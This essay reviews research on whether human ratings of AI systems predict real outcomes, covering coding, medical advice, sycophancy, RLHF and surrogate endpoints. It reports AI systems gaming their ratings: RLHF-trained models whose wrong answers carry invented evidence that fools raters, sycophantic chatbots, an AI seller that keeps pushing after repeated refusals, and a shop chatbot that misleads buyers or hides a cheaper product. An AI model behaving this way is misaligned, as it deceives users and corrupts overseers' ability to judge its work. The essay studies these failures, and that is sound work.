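Time spent on a task measures benefit to the user more directly than a sale does. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured it for 243 programmers, most of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as possible, either without AI or with one of seven assistants based on four models. Some assistants completed code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. Afterwards, the programmers who had an assistant rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10.

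| Model | Helpfulness rating | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 6.9 | 60 seconds shorter |

Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. A company choosing between the two CodeLlama models on ratings would have picked the smaller one, although programmers using the larger one took 74 seconds less per task. The larger model took about 10 seconds to answer in chat, compared with 5 for the smaller one, and more programmers complained that its code suggestions ignored the context. These annoyances may have lowered its ratings without slowing programmers down much.

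The ratings partly matched the time saved. Of the three models available in both forms, GPT-3.5 had the highest rating and saved the most time. GPT-4o's 6.9 comes only from chat, and programmers generally rated chat assistants higher. GPT-3.5's chat version got 6.3, and the researchers found no significant difference in speed between the two chat assistants.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not correlate with performance. But they compared only four models, so one model out of order can change the result. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with no AI, and no assistant significantly increased the number of tasks completed. The comparison also uses averages for each model, so it does not show whether the individual programmers who gave high ratings worked faster.

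Acceptance rates were similarly hard to interpret. Programmers accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, but only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. When the researchers checked the code up to a minute later, it still contained a larger share of the accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b than of those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the results for speed. Whether people keep using an output may therefore predict its value better than their first reaction does.

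### Approval without correctness

Training a model to win people's approval can raise their approval without making its answers correct more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers compared people's judgements of the models' work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback or, for programming, from an automatic substitute for that feedback.

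For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct and paid raters more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
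|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy automatic tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares raters' reactions to two wrong outputs for the same problem. In the second row, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

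Training made the models' errors harder to notice. Wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and wrong programs often passed every test that a rater wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. Laziness does not explain the result, because raters used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

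The three-minute limit probably mattered, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Raters therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Crowd workers similarly missed errors in assertive answers.

### Training on preferences that raised correctness

Flaws in the training may explain much of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the question-answering task, the model saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question.

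The reward model had no access to the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. Training on this reward strongly pushes a model to become more persuasive, with little chance of making it more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues fixed the version that used general human preferences and ran it again. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the full passage probably caused most of the improvement.

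This is evidence in favour of human preferences, because a reward model trained on people's general choices between answers helped make another model more accurate on a task with a known right answer. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, so it is unclear whether training also made the 28% of answers that were still wrong more convincing to people.

They did not rerun the other two versions either. In the programming task, shortening had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe flaw than in the question-answering task. The human results are still valid for the outputs that raters saw. Raters could see the whole passage, and they approved more wrong answers after training. It remains unclear how often ordinary training would produce such answers.

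Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has already led systems in public use to mislead people, and they distinguish this feedback from the judgements of hired raters. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button is often rewarding an answer they liked but have not checked.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

Lay people may also trust answers that experts doubt. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 medical questions and doctors' answers from a health website, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate. In one experiment, 96 people imagined being the patient and each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

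| | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, 1–5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction, 1–5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Tendency to follow the advice, 1–5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and any differences could be due to chance. People's tendency to follow the three kinds of advice did not differ significantly. If the less accurate answers were harmful, these ratings would have been little help in detecting the harm.

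The more accurate AI answers still averaged higher ratings than the less accurate ones on every row of the table. In the threshold model, the gap between 95% and 87% judged valid corresponds to about half a standard deviation of latent quality, but the gap in trustworthiness is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Since 87% of people accept the less accurate answers as valid, a patient who reads only one answer has little basis for judging its accuracy.

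Some answers labeled "less accurate" may have been mostly right. An answer got that label if one doctor called it accurate and the other three answered "maybe". The doctors also knew they were judging AI answers. Six other doctors who rated AI and human answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, while doctors who knew the source rated the AI answers lower.

The experiment shows a gap between lay trust and expert judgement, but some of that gap may come from the experts' suspicion of AI. It can't show that anyone came to harm, because the participants were not patients and nobody acted on the advice. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the share of inaccurate answers is weak evidence about current chatbots.

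### Advice that people prefer

People may sometimes give higher ratings to the version of a chatbot that has a worse effect on them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much) with 1,604 people in total.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a personal dispute based on posts to an online forum, where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Each person saw an AI answer that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum, and responded as if they were the writer. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that was set up to be either sycophantic or not.

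The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other version, in points on 7-point scales.

| | Written dispute | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Because the study assigned the versions at random, sycophancy is the likely cause of both the higher ratings and the lower willingness to make amends. A developer who chose between the versions by their quality ratings would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

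Whether that is worse for the user depends on the dispute. In the first experiment, forum readers had agreed that the writer was at fault. In the second, nobody checked who was right, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. Both experiments also measured people's stated intentions straight after the exchange, not whether they later made peace with anyone.

The study compared two chatbots and had no group that used neither, so some of the difference may come from the less flattering chatbot encouraging people to see the other side. An exploratory analysis is partly consistent with this, since the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Which chatbot caused the difference matters little to a developer choosing between the two, but it matters for the claim that sycophantic chatbots leave people worse off than no chatbot would.

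The experiments also do not show that higher ratings generally go with worse intentions. Sycophancy raised ratings and made people less willing to repair the relationship, but a more practical suggestion about how to apologise might increase both ratings and willingness. Among people who used the same version, those who found its advice clearest may have rated it higher and been more willing to repair the relationship.

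### Good answers and users' decisions

A chatbot capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person who asks. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 online participants, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Doctors wrote medical scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a language model, while a control group used other methods, such as online searches or their own judgement.

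The people with a language model made no better decisions than the control group, although the models did well on standard medical tests. Participants often did not know which details to give the model. Small changes in a question's wording could produce very different answers. The answers often mixed good and bad suggestions, which people struggled to tell apart.

Nobody in the trial scored the models' answers and compared those scores with participants' decisions, so the results cannot show that ratings fail to predict decisions. They do suggest that raters who judge answers to complete, well-written questions are likely to miss the problems that arise when a user forgets to mention an important symptom. A clinician who reads the user's whole conversation might notice the missing detail and give a lower score.

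Participants were also responding to invented scenarios rather than their own symptoms. Sick people may describe their condition better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened. The trial measured the quality of participants' decisions, not their health outcomes.

The coding study by Mozannar and colleagues found a weaker version of this gap. On a standard set of programming problems, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better models tended to help people more, but a large gain in test scores did not guarantee a large gain in speed.

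The benefit also seemed to depend on the type of task. Programmers with AI took 26.3% less time on data manipulation tasks and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithm problems. A single helpfulness rating at the end of a session would not show these differences.

A series of good replies can also add up to a bad conversation. Chen and colleagues took 50 points in successful sales conversations and compared the AI seller's next reply with the human consultant's. Each won 19 times, and 12 comparisons were ties. The AI's replies scored higher for empathy, 3.86 to 2.88. Yet in six of the ten full conversations they examined, the AI seller kept pushing after the parent had turned it down at least three times. Raters who see one reply at a time would have little chance of noticing this.

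### Other people's judgement as the standard

Some of the evidence against ratings relies on other human judgements. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were correct. Four doctors decided which medical answers were accurate, and forum readers decided who was at fault in the written disputes. These studies show that hurried, untrained or sympathetic raters can disagree with people who have more time, knowledge or distance, but not that human judgement is useless for evaluating AI.

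Developers can reduce some of these weaknesses. The programming students could run code and had more time than the readers, and before training their error rate was lower, at 31.3% compared with about 42%. The tasks and raters also differed, so time and tools may not fully explain the gap. But giving raters the source material and enough time to check it removes two obvious causes of mistaken approval.

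Better checking would help less with the disputes. A rater can verify a quotation or run a program, but whether a person should apologise depends partly on how much they value the relationship and how the other person responds. Raters who read more carefully may notice that a chatbot has ignored the other side of an argument, but someone would have to ask both people some weeks later to learn whether its advice helped.

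## How to test a rating against an outcome

To test whether a rating predicts an outcome, researchers need both for the same outputs or systems. The way they collect them can create a link between the two or hide one. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, uses the example of a company's customer-support chatbot to work out when a company can release a change based on its test scores, without first trying it on users. His scores come from automated evaluations, but most of his reasoning also applies to human ratings.

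### Planning the study

The company should first write down how it will use the rating, for example to flag individual answers for a person to check or to decide which of two versions to release. These uses need different data because a rating can predict which answers work without predicting which version works better.

The company then has to choose an outcome and a time to measure it. In Schultzberg's example, the chatbot succeeds if it solves the customer's problem without handing over to a human and the customer does not get in touch again within seven days. An hour would be too short because many customers would not have tried the solution yet, and six months would be too long because some would have replaced the product. Even after seven days, a customer who has given up in frustration looks the same as one whose problem is gone. The company could phone a random sample of the customers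 who did not get back in touch to estimate how many gave up. It should also settle on one outcome before it sees any data. If it tried ten unrelated outcomes, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" link by luck.

Raters should score the answers before anyone knows the outcome, because knowing it changes the scores. In a shopping experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that one chatbot's average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 after buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs. Ratings collected after the outcome is known would match it partly because the raters had already seen it. Several people should also score the same answers so that the company can estimate the ratings' reliability.

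The answers need to vary in quality. If they all come from the current chatbot, nearly all may get a 5, leaving little variation to link to the outcome. The company can add answers from older versions or weaker models, and include more hard questions. The correlation in this wider mix can be higher than in ordinary use, just as oversampling buyers inflated the correlations in the sales study by Chen and colleagues, so it also helps to report the success rate at each rating.

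Easy questions can create a false link between ratings and outcomes, because the chatbot answers them well and customers would probably have solved the problem anyway. Random assignment prevents this. The company can prepare two answers to each question, have raters score both, and randomly choose which one the customer receives. To compare versions of the chatbot, it can randomly assign each customer to one version. Random assignment is ethical only if experts consider both options acceptable, so the company can learn little this way about the most dangerous outputs.

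Finally, the company should test the fitted relation on new data. Suppose it predicts that 60% of customers succeed after an answer rated 4 and 75% after a 5. Schultzberg recommends fitting a line to the actual results against the predicted ones. The line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean that real differences were only half as large as predicted, so the gap between a 4 and a 5 would be 7.5 percentage points instead of 15. If the company wants to judge future versions, the new data must come from versions it did not use to fit the relation, not just from answers it held back from the old versions.

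### Predicting outputs and predicting systems

The four invented systems in the table show why the intended use matters. Success is the share of customers who solve their problem.

| System | Answers rated 5 | Success after a 5 | Success after a lower score | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 90% | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| M | 70% | 75% | 45% | 66% |
| N | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| P | 70% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

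If the company compares L with M, ratings predict which of each system's answers work, but not which system works better. Within each system, customers are 30 percentage points more likely to succeed after an answer rated 5, but L gets more 5s while M solves more problems. L might write in a polished style that earns 5s even for answers that fail.

The reverse is true of N and P. N gets more fives and solves more problems than P, but within each system, answers rated 5 are no more likely to solve the problem than answers rated lower. Raters may notice that N is generally more competent, but whether a particular answer works depends on details of the customer's device that they cannot see.

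Data from two systems can illustrate a pattern without establishing it. Even a study of 10,000 answers from four systems has only four data points about systems. Schultzberg simulated a rule that releases a change without a user trial only if the estimated risk that the change brings no benefit is at most 5%. Even when all his assumptions held, the actual error rate exceeded 5% for 20% of simulated companies with records of 100 past changes, and for 6% of those with 400. Few developers have ratings and outcomes for that many versions.

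Pooling different kinds of change can also make a score look more predictive than it is. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change and, within each, the effect on the score is unrelated to the effect on the outcome. One class tends to raise both and the other tends to lower both, so when he pools them, the score appears to explain 81% of the variation in outcomes. A company could make this mistake by pooling full model replacements with small edits to the model's instructions. It might learn from its ratings that new models help more than small edits, but not which of two small edits to release.

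### How a ceiling weakens the test

Errors in the rating and in the outcome both shrink the correlation between them, which statisticians call attenuation:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose that the true correlation is 0.5, the rating has a reliability of 0.4 because most scores are near the top, and the outcome has a reliability of 0.8. The expected correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28. The number of outputs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r*, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is roughly

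n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

where arctanh is a function that makes the error in a correlation approximately normal. A correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 outputs and one of 0.28 takes about 98. Adding raters recovers some of the loss. With four raters per output, the reliability of the average rating rises from 0.4 to 0.73 and the company needs only about 52 outputs. It would pay for 208 ratings instead of 98, which is worthwhile if each outcome costs much more to collect than a rating.

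A narrow range of ratings also weakens the correlation. If *u* is the standard deviation of the ratings in the study divided by their standard deviation across the full range of outputs, the correlation becomes

r_restricted = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If the spread falls to 40% of its full width, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.2 / √0.79, or about 0.22, and the company needs about 150 outputs to detect it. The company should not simply apply one formula after the other, because reliability falls when the spread shrinks and the two formulas may count part of the same loss twice.

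Researchers can reverse both formulas to estimate the correlation without error or with a full range of outputs, but near a ceiling the estimates are only approximate. The attenuation formula requires errors to be unrelated to quality, but a rater who misjudges an excellent output can only score it too low. The range formula applies to samples that leave out some outputs, and it requires a straight-line relation with equal scatter around the line. With a ceiling, the excellent outputs stay in the sample and all get the same score, although their outcomes still differ.

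The range correction can produce a large error. Suppose raters give each output either a top score or a lower one, and their underlying impressions correlate with the outcome at 0.5. If impressions and outcomes are normally distributed and half the outputs get the top score, the scores correlate with the outcome at 0.40. If the outputs improve until 97.7% get the top score, the correlation falls to 0.18. The standard deviation of the scores is then 30% of its earlier value, and the range correction raises the correlation to 0.53 when it should recover 0.40.

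When most ratings are near the top of the scale, a weak correlation with an outcome doesn't prove that the rating is invalid. Correcting the correlation for unreliability can't prove that the rating is valid either, because the correction widens the confidence interval as it raises the estimate. For example, a correlation of 0.28 across 50 outputs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.52. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, the corrected estimate is about 0.5, with an interval of about 0 to 0.92. Using more raters or more varied outputs would help more than the correction does.

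Sometimes measurement error can't explain a weak link between a rating and an outcome. Schultzberg analysed 183 pairs of headlines that the media site Upworthy had tested on its readers. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Reliability was high, at 0.93 for differences in clarity and 0.74 for differences in clicks. Even after correction for measurement error, clarity explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks. The scores may still be valid measures of clarity, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point of the story.

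### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints. Blood pressure is a successful example. According to *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993), trials had shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so makers of new blood-pressure drugs only had to show that their drugs lowered it.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a surrogate that lacked this evidence. Heart-attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death, but according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether drug treatment reduced the risk. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats, but patients taking them died from arrhythmia 3.6 times as often as patients taking a placebo, according to Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*.

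The original correlation came from comparing patients with one another, but a doctor needs to know what happens when a drug changes the surrogate. Extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them does not repair it. CAST is one such case. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes another, in which a drug for severe sepsis helped patients recover from shock within 72 hours but increased deaths.

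In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to check a surrogate. *Identification of surrogate endpoints in patients with locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, a cancer study that applies his approach, lists four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

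The fourth criterion means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they had does not improve our prediction:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The drugs in CAST met the first three criteria, although they increased deaths instead of reducing them. They failed the fourth. If suppressing premature beats had accounted for their whole effect, deaths should have fallen, so the drugs must also have caused harm in another way.

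For a chatbot, the treatment is a switch from one system to another and the surrogate is the rating. The fourth criterion requires customers whose chats were rated 5 to succeed equally often with either system. The rating fails this criterion for L and M, because 60% of those customers succeed with L and 75% with M.

Few surrogates could pass. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Even if a rating passed, that would not be enough to justify releasing new versions on ratings alone. Schultzberg proves that the fourth criterion can hold within every past change even when a change's effect on the score doesn't help predict its effect on the outcome. This could happen, for example, if higher scores went with better outcomes for some changes and worse outcomes for others. He also proves that the two effects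 can match perfectly when the criterion fails. A company that wants to predict the effects of new versions therefore has to compare the effects of many past versions on both the score and the outcome.

### When training breaks the link

A rating that predicts an outcome today may stop doing so once a developer trains systems to raise it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target. A chatbot could raise its ratings by padding its answers without adding the step that users need, and a shop's chatbot could do so by making false claims that please customers.

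Liang and colleagues produced this effect with simulated customers. Each customer required a feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers scored each decision for what they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1.

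The researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on feedback that the simulated customers gave right after the conversation. Its average rating rose to about 4.9 out of 5, which would have looked like excellent service, but its average utility fell to −0.71. Since only unsuitable purchases score below 0, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed.

A change of style can stop ratings from tracking the outcome, even when nobody intends to exploit them. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a new version raises the share of good answers by two percentage points, to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from both. The measured share of good answers therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point. Schultzberg writes about automated judges, but the arithmetic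 is the same for human raters who dislike the new style.

Developers therefore need to check the link again for each new system. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose fitting the relation between cheap scores and expensive labels on one system, then collecting a few labels for every new system. If the average gap between actual and predicted labels clearly differs from zero, the developer should refit the relation or stop using it for that system. In their test, the check flagged a deliberately unhelpful system and passed three ordinary ones. GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels, so the test does not show how well the check works with users' outcomes.

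Small declines take more outcomes to detect than large ones. If a company expects 70% of customers to succeed, it needs about 660 outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 65%, and about 165 to detect a drop to 60%.

A company that releases every high-scoring version without a trial stops collecting the comparisons that would show whether high-scoring versions still produce better outcomes. Schultzberg recommends testing a random share of those versions in a user trial anyway. Similarly, *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* recommends that trials with a surrogate as their main result continue to record deaths from the cancer.

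### Ratings given after the consequences

Liang and colleagues also tried to improve the feedback by showing evaluators the consequences of a purchase before they judged the chatbot. The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer in two shops, decided what to buy, and simulated the consequences. It then chose the shop with the better service, and the researchers trained the chatbot on about 10,000 such choices. The evaluator had either partial hindsight, meaning it knew only whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, or "oracle" hindsight, meaning it had full information about the consequences.

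The chatbot can influence what a customer buys, but not the simulator's output about the purchase. A false claim about 8K resolution gains the chatbot little, because the evaluator has the correct information before giving feedback. Partial hindsight raised the average utility of Llama-2-7B's advice from −0.71 to 0.18. When Llama-2-7B simulated the consequences itself, average utility still reached 0.12, so the simulator did not have to be much more capable than the chatbot.

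The researchers then recruited 200 people. Each person used one of two chatbots based on the newer Llama-3-8B in one of ten shopping scenarios, decided whether to buy, and then gave a rating. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
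|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings differed by only 0.05, much less than the standard error of about 0.14, so they could not separate the two. The second ratings differed by more than a point and were higher for the chatbot with the higher utility. First ratings correlated significantly with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight but not for the other one. This is consistent with the idea that training on immediate ratings weakens the correlation, but with about 100 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a weak one.

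All of these consequences were hypothetical. Participants spent no money on the products and did not have to use an unsuitable television afterwards. There is also little evidence that the simulated evaluator resembles real customers. Its preference matched the majority view of 30 people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true match rate as low as 74%.

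Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a product either has a feature or lacks it. For a personal dispute, a simulator would have to predict how the other person would react, and training would reward advice that fits its predictions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many steps.

Even in the shop, the evaluator could judge only what it saw. One simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop sold two such models, for $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the customer's requirement, so an evaluator with partial hindsight would have had no reason to mark the chatbot down for hiding the cheaper model.
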